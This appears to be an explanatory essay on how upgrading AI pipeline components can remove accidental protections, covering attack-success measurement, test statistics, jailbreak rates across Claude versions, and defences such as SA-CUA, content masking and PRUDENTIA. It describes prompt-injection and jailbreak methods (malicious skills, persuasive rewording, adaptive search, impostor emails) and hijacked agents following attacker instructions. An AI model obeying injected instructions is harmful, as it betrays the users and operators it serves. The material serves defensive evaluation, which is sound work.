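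SkillSafetyBench contains a real grid of this kind. It tests coding agents that use skills, which are packages of instructions and files for a particular sort of task. The user is honest, and the malicious material is in the skill or the files around it. There are 155 attacks, built on 47 ordinary tasks. Jin and colleagues ran two of their models in both Codex and Claude Code, with these attack success rates:

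| Model | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 33.5% | 34.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 50.3% | 33.5% |

Switching from MiniMax to GLM raised the rate by 16.8 points in Codex and lowered it by 0.7 points in Claude Code, so the effect of the switch differed by 17.5 points between the two harnesses. GLM completed about twice as many of the users' tasks as MiniMax in both harnesses, so its greater ability cannot fully explain the extra harm in Codex. With 155 attacks for each combination of model and harness, the 95% range for the 17.5-point difference is wide, from about 2 to 33 points, but excludes zero. An operator who tested the switch in Claude Code but used Codex would have expected no change.

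Whether two parts seem to interact can depend on how one measures their effects. In tests of browser agents, Anthropic found attack success rates of 13.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 8.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 without safeguards, and 1.9% and 1.4% with improved safeguards. Switching from Sonnet to Opus cut the rate by 5.8 percentage points without safeguards but only 0.5 with the improved ones. The proportional cuts were much closer, at 42% and 26%. Since the chances of passing successive stages multiply, an operator should check the proportions before concluding that two parts affect each other. In the invented grid, doubling the rate and then raising it by half would give only 6%, which is less than the combined rate shown, so the parts interact on either measure.

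### An attacker that never gets lost

A weak agent can make any defence look good. In *CELLMATE*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested a browser defence that checks each request to a website and blocks those that the user's task doesn't call for. When they repeated WASP's attacks without any defence, most failed anyway, so a defence tested on those attacks would have received credit for the agents' own failures.

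They therefore wrote 12 scripts, one for each of WASP's attacker goals on GitLab. Each script carries out the attacker's goal directly, for example by deleting a project or giving a stranger access to it. In this substitution test, the script replaces the whole agent, including its refusals, and so represents an agent the attacker fully controls. The user's tasks, also from WASP, were to comment on an issue and to upvote one. CELLMATE's policy layer allowed the browser to read and write issues, and the defence blocked all 12 scripts.

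A more skilled model shouldn't change this result, because it depends on the permissions rather than on the agent's incompetence. All 12 goals needed an action that the user's task did not. Meng and colleagues left out WASP's Reddit goals, which mostly involve posting harmful text, because the user might have allowed posting. On GitLab, too, a hijacked agent with permission to comment could post whatever the attacker wanted. The defence also relies on a description of GitLab's operations that the researchers wrote by hand, and someone has to update it when the site changes. An operator should rerun the scripts after such a change, which takes little compute because they don't involve a model.

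The scripts give a worst case, since a real agent may refuse. Running ordinary attacks as well gives the current success rate, and the gap between the two is the protection the agent itself provides, whether by refusing the attack or failing to carry it out.

### Counting only the runs that finished the job

Jin and colleagues dealt with incompetence differently. They calculated the attack success rate both overall and among only the runs in which the agent fully completed the user's task, since in those runs the agent was evidently not too confused to work.

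By this measure, attack success ranged from 24.2% (15 of 62 runs) for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code to 53.6% (30 of 56) for GLM-5.1 in Codex. Two of the models tested in Codex changed places:

| Model in Codex | All runs | Runs that completed the user's task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.8% | 34.8% (23 of 66) |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 33.5% | 44.4% (12 of 27) |

MiniMax looked safer than GPT-5.5 across all runs but less safe when unfinished runs were excluded, as one would expect if its incompetence had been protecting users. The evidence is weak, though, because the 95% ranges overlap (about 24–47% for GPT-5.5 and 28–63% for MiniMax) and the two models completed different sets of tasks.

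The measure can also be biased, because the attack itself affects whether the agent finishes. On 60 of the cases, GPT-5.4 in Codex completed 50.0% of the tasks without an attack and 31.7% with one. Of the 23 successful attacks, only eight occurred in runs that also completed the user's task. The measure leaves out the other 15, including any that did so much damage that the agent could not finish.

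The bias can also run in the other direction. An agent that notices an attack and stops work has protected its user, but its run does not count either, so the remaining runs make the agent look less safe than it is. An operator can avoid both problems by using a separate run without the attack to select cases, as Feng and colleagues did in V3AST-Bench, so that the attack does not affect which cases count.

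### How many failed attacks are enough?

WASP has 84 test cases. Suppose that none of the attacks succeeds against a new version of an agent. If the true success rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

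For 84 trials, p is about 3.5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* uses the same formula for side effects that do not occur in a small medical trial. The formula also applies to AI test results. According to The Decoder, attacks on browser agents that use Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were independent, the true rate could still be as high as 2.3%.

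An operator needs 299 trials without a success to show that the success rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1% (Kaur, 2026, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*).

Comparing two versions can take even more trials. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,679 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%. Large changes are much easier to detect. Fifty attacks on each version would usually reveal a jump from 2% to 20%, like the one in the invented grid. A modest test can therefore catch the sudden loss of an important protection, but it can't show that the pipeline is very safe.

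These numbers are too optimistic if the test cases resemble one another. WASP's 84 cases consist of 21 attacker goals in four variations each, and an agent that resists one variation will probably resist the others. A standard correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in each group and ρ is the correlation between cases in the same group. With four cases to a group and an invented correlation of 0.5, the 84 cases are equivalent to only about 34 independent ones, and the highest rate compatible with the results rises from 3.5% to about 8.5%. Kaur warns that this use of the correction is only approximate.

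### When the attacker learns

Both the 3.5% and the 299 depend on every attempt having the same chance of success and no attempt affecting another. These conditions don't hold when attackers study each failure and change their approach. Their hundredth attempt may be far more likely to succeed than their first, so 299 failures in a row are weak evidence about the next attempt. Kaur counts such a campaign as a single trial, however many attempts it contains. A second trial requires a fresh start by someone who hasn't seen the first attacker's notes. After one failed campaign, the formula's upper bound on the next campaign's success rate is 95%.

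Testing an upgraded model only against old attacks can make it look safer than it is. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that resisted known injections much better than its predecessor. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. The testers then developed new attacks for the updated model, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time on tasks not used to develop them.

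Repeating an attack also makes it more likely to succeed. On five malicious tasks, NIST found an average success rate of 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25. If every attempt on every task had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always succeed. The tasks must therefore have differed in difficulty, so repeating the same few tasks can't replace testing a wider range of them.

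A failed campaign is informative only if the attackers could have broken a weak system. Kaur recommends running the same campaign against a pipeline with a known weakness as a positive control. Suppose a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a system, the odds that the system is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. If the campaign instead breaks 85% of acceptable systems, a failed attempt cuts those odds by only a third. The attackers should also vary in what they know about the pipeline, from seeing only its outputs to knowing how it works inside.

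### Last version's results

Even a minor upgrade should go through these tests. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested three Claude models with the same 7,826 harmful requests and two automated attacks. One attack rewords a request persuasively in a single attempt, and the other uses the model's replies to search for a wording that works. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models judged the response harmful.

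| Model, oldest to newest | Persuasion | Adaptive search | Both methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.00% | 8.52% | 5.76% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.42% | 5.02% | 2.72% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.63% | 8.75% | 8.19% |

Safety improved from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 and then got worse in a point release, Fable 5.1, though not on every measure. The success rate of adaptive search on requests that endanger children fell from 10.2% for Fable 5 to 5.5% for Fable 5.1. Franco concludes that an operator should not carry an assessment over from one version to the next, even for a point upgrade.

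The size of the decline is uncertain because Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two models. Franco did not test the older attacker against Fable 5.1 or the newer one against Fable 5. The second test would show how much of the decline came from the attacker. A stronger attacker would not explain the improvement on child safety.

Part of the difference also comes from how often the models replied. Fable 5 answered 56.1% of the attempts and Fable 5.1 answered 76.4%. Among answered attempts, adaptive search succeeded 9.7% of the time against Fable 5 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1, a fairly small gap. Persuasion succeeded 0.7% and 9.5% of the time, so Fable 5.1 was easier to persuade even when only answered attempts are counted.

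Developers' own tests also show both declines and improvements in safety. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and that Claude Opus 5 resisted injections better than Opus 4.8 in coding, computer use and browsing. Results may not carry over between settings. According to VentureBeat, a coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 injection attempts. When the same model used a graphical interface without safeguards, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6% had succeeded by the 200th.

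### Which combinations to test

Testing every combination of component versions would be expensive. A pipeline with five components, each in an old and a new version, has 32 combinations, and running 299 trials of each would take 9,568 trials. Cost also led the researcher Franco to abandon a third method of attack against Fable 5.1. There is also no agreed method for such testing, since *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), a review of 66 studies, lists reproducible testing of whole systems among the field's open problems.

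But users will never encounter most of the 32 combinations. The operator needs results for the pipeline in use, the one about to replace it and any mixture that users will encounter during a gradual release. The remaining cells of a two-by-two grid are useful mainly when harm has risen and nobody knows why, or when the register of accidental protections shows that one component's protection depends on another. For example, a text encoder's inability to read Chinese might stop protecting the system if the rewriter starts to translate. This approach can miss harm that requires three changes at once, like the 18 unsafe sets of three that Zhang and colleagues found among agents' updates to themselves.

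The operator also has to choose which attacks to test. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that had beaten the more robust models in the Gray Swan competition were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, but not the other way round. Attacks that have worked on robust models are therefore a good place to start. More of the trials should go to the attacks that would do the most damage, because a low success rate matters more when an attack steals files than when it sends a harmless email. A severity scale can help identify these attacks.

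Dropping attacks that have never succeeded would save money but defeat the purpose of the test. Some of those attacks failed only because the old component couldn't understand them or carry them out, and they are the ones most likely to start working after an upgrade.

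## What should be done about an accidental protection once it is found?

An operator who finds an accidental protection can keep it under supervision, freeze the component's version, replace the protection with a designed safeguard, or turn it into a deliberate limit. Replacement is usually the best long-term choice, because the operator can then improve the component freely. But a designed safeguard takes time to build, and some protection has to stay in place until it is ready.

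### Keeping it without counting on it

Keeping the protection takes the least work at first. In the invented register entry, the text encoder that couldn't read Chinese prevented 24 harmful pictures for every 300 harmful requests. An operator who removed that protection on principle, without replacing it, would let those pictures through. Keeping it requires a review trigger, such as the weekly test with harmless Chinese requests, and an owner who can delay an upgrade.

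Accidental protections hurt honest users most. The same encoder failed on 97 of 100 harmless requests in Chinese. A malicious user who knows English can switch languages, but an honest user who speaks only Chinese can't use the service. Protections that depend on language are therefore among the hardest to justify keeping.

Keeping a protection can also create false confidence. A manager who sees no harmful pictures from Chinese requests may decide that a Chinese prompt filter isn't worth paying for. The operator can avoid this mistake by calculating the rate of harm as if the protection were gone, which in the example gives 8%. If the operator tolerates only 1%, other safeguards would have to stop seven of every eight of those pictures. The service depends on the accidental protection until they can. After that, the operator may keep it as an extra layer, and the main question is whether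 it justifies the burden on honest users.

### Freezing the version

An operator that runs its own copy of a model can keep using the same version. An operator that rents a model can use that version only until the supplier retires it, as OpenAI did with DALL·E 3.

Freezing the model's version may not be enough to keep the protection. In the robot arm tests, raising the same model's reasoning effort removed most of the accidental safety, so the operator has to freeze the settings too. A change in a neighbouring component could also remove the protection, for example if a rewriter starts to translate.

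Freezing also means missing improvements. An operator who kept Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a browser agent to preserve its clumsiness would have missed the much stronger resistance to prompt injection that Anthropic measured in Sonnet 4.6. Attackers can also keep looking for ways around a version that never changes. Freezing makes the most sense when it has an end date and someone is building a replacement.

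### Replacing it: hiding the attacker's text

For agents that read material written by strangers, the most thorough replacement for an accidental protection is to keep that material away from the model that decides what to do. Incompetence protects the user only because a hijacked agent often fails to complete the attacker's task. This separation is meant to prevent hijacking entirely, and if it succeeds, the agent's ability to complete such tasks no longer matters.

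SA-CUA, a defence for computer-use agents that Seip and colleagues published in October 2026, works like this:

1. A classifier checks the user's request and sends it back if it is too vague. "Follow the instructions on screen" fails, because a stranger's text could then define the task.
2. Software covers the whole screen, then uncovers only the parts that fixed rules identify as trusted, such as menus and buttons. A language model proposes the rules from the page's layout with the text removed. A later check does read the text, but it can only discard rules, which leaves more of the screen covered.
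3. A planning model sees the partly covered screen and chooses the actions.
4. When the planner needs something from a covered part, it asks a second model, which sees the whole screen but cannot act. The answer must be of a fixed type, such as a date or an email address, and it reaches the planner as a sealed value that the planner can't read.
5. Before the planner can read the value or use it in an action with consequences, the system has to verify it. A component that hasn't seen the value works out what to expect from trusted sources, such as the user's request or address book. Software then compares the two.
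6. The software blocks clicks and typing in the covered parts.

Suppose an impostor emails from an address that looks like a colleague's and asks for a sales report. The second model may pass on the impostor's address, but it doesn't match the colleague's address in the address book, so the planner can't send the report there. A more capable planner would be no more dangerous in this case, because it never reads the impostor's message. Even if the impostor takes over the second model, that model can only supply a wrong value, which fails the comparison. This protection depends on the rules being right and the software working as intended.

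Seip and colleagues compared SA-CUA with an unprotected agent and with CaMeL-CUA, an earlier design that writes its whole plan before it sees the screen. The table shows results with Qwen3.8-27B as the planner. The first two columns of figures come from the 65 adapted RedTeamCUA tasks, and the last comes from 36 computer tasks without attacks.

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
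|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 46.2% | 95.4% | 58.3% |
| CaMeL-CUA | 0% | 18.5% | 8.3% |
| SA-CUA | 0% | 86.2% | 30.6% |

CaMeL-CUA's zero would be weak evidence by itself, since an agent that completes so few of its users' tasks would probably complete few attacks too. SA-CUA's zero is more convincing because that agent could clearly do the work. It also resisted all the attacks in the adapted WASP tasks and in the tasks where the attacker replaced a value.

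SA-CUA completed only about half as many of the ordinary tasks as the unprotected agent, partly because some tasks depend on information that no trusted source can confirm. For example, if a user asks for a laptop with a certain feature, the seller's own description may be the only evidence that a laptop has it. With GPT-5.6-Luna as the planner, SA-CUA used 7.5 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, and caching lowered this to 4.2 times.

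SA-CUA doesn't protect secrets, so the agent could still reveal private information in a public post. The tests also treated GitHub as a reliable reference, although strangers can publish there.

### Who decides what to hide?

The content masking of Nikolić and colleagues uses the opposite default, showing the agent the whole page except for the parts labelled as untrusted. The design assumes that the site's owner is honest and, in the main experiments, that the owner supplies the labels. Labelling can take little work, since 15 to 30 rules per site covered GitLab, Reddit and Booking.com.

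Showing more of the page preserves more of the agent's usefulness. On ten test websites with complete labels, agents did about as well with masking as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. None of the strengthened WASP attacks succeeded. But a missing label in this design exposes the agent to an attacker's text, while a missing rule in SA-CUA only hides something useful.

Seip and colleagues tested both methods with a language model writing the rules for web pages. With GPT-5.6-Luna, content masking left 36.7% of the untrusted free text visible, while SA-CUA left none. SA-CUA also hid 56.3% of the trusted elements, compared with 4.7% for content masking. Nikolić and colleagues had found a much lower miss rate in their own test, between 0% and 8.5% on three sites. But they counted kinds of elements rather than individual elements and defined untrusted content more narrowly, so the figures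 aren't directly comparable.

Content masking also lets a second model answer questions about hidden text, but only with a number, a date, yes or no, or a choice from a list. An attacker can't send an instruction through such an answer but may be able to make the answer wrong. For instance, if the agent has to choose a repository, the attacker could make a malicious one look like the right match. Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest asking the user to confirm sensitive actions. SA-CUA's comparison with trusted sources is meant to close the gap without asking the user.

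*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduced PRUDENTIA, which attaches the labels to data. Anything derived from untrusted data becomes untrusted too. Once the planner has read untrusted data, the software stops it from taking consequential actions unless a person approves them. The planner is given these rules and tries to make plans that need fewer approvals. For example, if an email contains a list of ten jobs, the planner can ask the user to vouch for the email once instead of asking for ten separate approvals.

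On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, OpenAI's o3-mini with PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of the tasks without any human approval. A basic agent that needed approval for every consequential action completed 24.3%. On WASP, injections hijacked basic agents in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and site, and never hijacked PRUDENTIA. PRUDENTIA needed no approvals on WASP, but WASP is an easy test for this kind of design because the user's tasks don't require the agent to read the injected text.

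Kolluri and colleagues assume that the user, the planner and the tools are trustworthy, and that the person asked for approval will reject a harmful action. The last assumption is the weakest, because people who see many approval requests tend to start approving them without reading them. An attacker might also influence what a request shows.

SA-CUA, content masking and PRUDENTIA are all designed for trusted users, so none prevents misuse. For the image service, the replacement would have to be a prompt filter and an image checker that interpret Chinese requests at least as well as the new encoder. Both would need retesting, and perhaps upgrading, whenever the encoder or the generator improved.

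### Limiting a component on purpose

An operator can also keep an inability as a deliberate limit. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) discusses such limits and argues that risk generally grows with a system's autonomy (how independently it acts), generality (how many kinds of task it can do) and intelligence (how well it does them). A system that lacks one of these is easier to control. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is extremely good at that one task but can't do others and doesn't act on its own. A robotic lawnmower acts on its own but can only mow.

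Developers limit an agent's autonomy by restricting what it can affect, for example by running it in a sandbox. They can limit a model's generality through machine unlearning, which suppresses its knowledge of a dangerous subject. Unlearning also removes some legitimate uses and is hard to make permanent. Even methods designed to resist tampering have withstood only a few hundred steps of hostile retraining. Filtering the training data is more durable. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, a model trained without text about biological hazards was over ten times more resistant to relearning the subject than models protected by methods applied after training.

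Limiting intelligence means choosing a model no more capable than the job requires. This comes closest to what accidental protections already do, and Bengio and colleagues present it as a goal for research. But a weaker model may be easier to manipulate, as GPT-4o mini was in Owiredu-Ashley's tests. A limit on autonomy is usually safer because software outside the model can enforce it.

An operator could turn the accidental 30-second limit on some speech encoders into a deliberate one by documenting the limit and the reason for it, using separate software to cut off anything longer, and testing the cut-off before every release. The limit would then still apply if the operator switched to an encoder that accepts longer recordings. Users who want to speak for longer would still be inconvenienced, but the operator would have chosen the limit and could explain it to them.

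For the encoder that can't read Chinese, however, the same approach would mean openly refusing all requests in Chinese, and few operators would want to defend that policy. If an operator wouldn't adopt a limit openly, that is a good reason not to leave it in place undisclosed.

### Who must reassess after a change?

Under the EU's AI Act, certain systems count as new and must be assessed again after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. If another company makes the change, that company becomes the provider and takes on the duties (Schnurr, 2026, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*).

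These rules cover high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or act as safety components in regulated products. Most image services and general web agents fall outside them. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, postponed the high-risk requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The amendments have been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

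The amended Act gives providers a reason to leave old components in place. A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, so upgrading a component could end the exemption. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned providers from offering systems that produce realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, if this outcome is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. A model that cannot produce such images may fall outside the ban by accident. If an upgrade enables it to produce them, the ban could apply, so the provider would need safeguards in place before releasing the new version.

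A pipeline can also change without a substantial modification to any single component. Schnurr describes a hypothetical hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first system's provider recalibrates it, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. Because the provider declared this kind of update in advance, it probably doesn't count as a substantial modification. But the alarm system now receives estimates unlike those its makers tested it with, and it may perform worse although nobody has changed it. The Act doesn't make clear who should reassess the combination.

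The EU AI Act only partly covers a supplier's unannounced model update. Schnurr considers a hiring tool whose vendor swaps the underlying general-purpose model for a newer one. The swap may be a substantial modification if it affects compliance and the original assessment didn't allow for it. The definition doesn't require the change to be announced, so an unannounced update can qualify too. But a provider can't reassess a change it doesn't know about, and Schnurr finds little in the Act on how companies should notify one another. In June 2026, the European Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

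The Act requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs, and the Digital Omnibus introduced fines for breaching this duty. A provider can use that agreement to demand notice of model updates. Operators of other systems have to negotiate such terms without this legal requirement.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a different method for medical devices that contain AI. In 2022, Congress gave it the power to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will test them and what effect they may have on risk. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission, but other changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness need one. An unannounced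 update from a supplier would hardly fit such a plan, because the manufacturer could not have run the promised tests before the new model reached patients.

A plan of this kind could also guard against losing an accidental protection, but only if it tests more than the component's accuracy. The tests would have to include attacks on the whole pipeline and harmless tasks that the old component failed.
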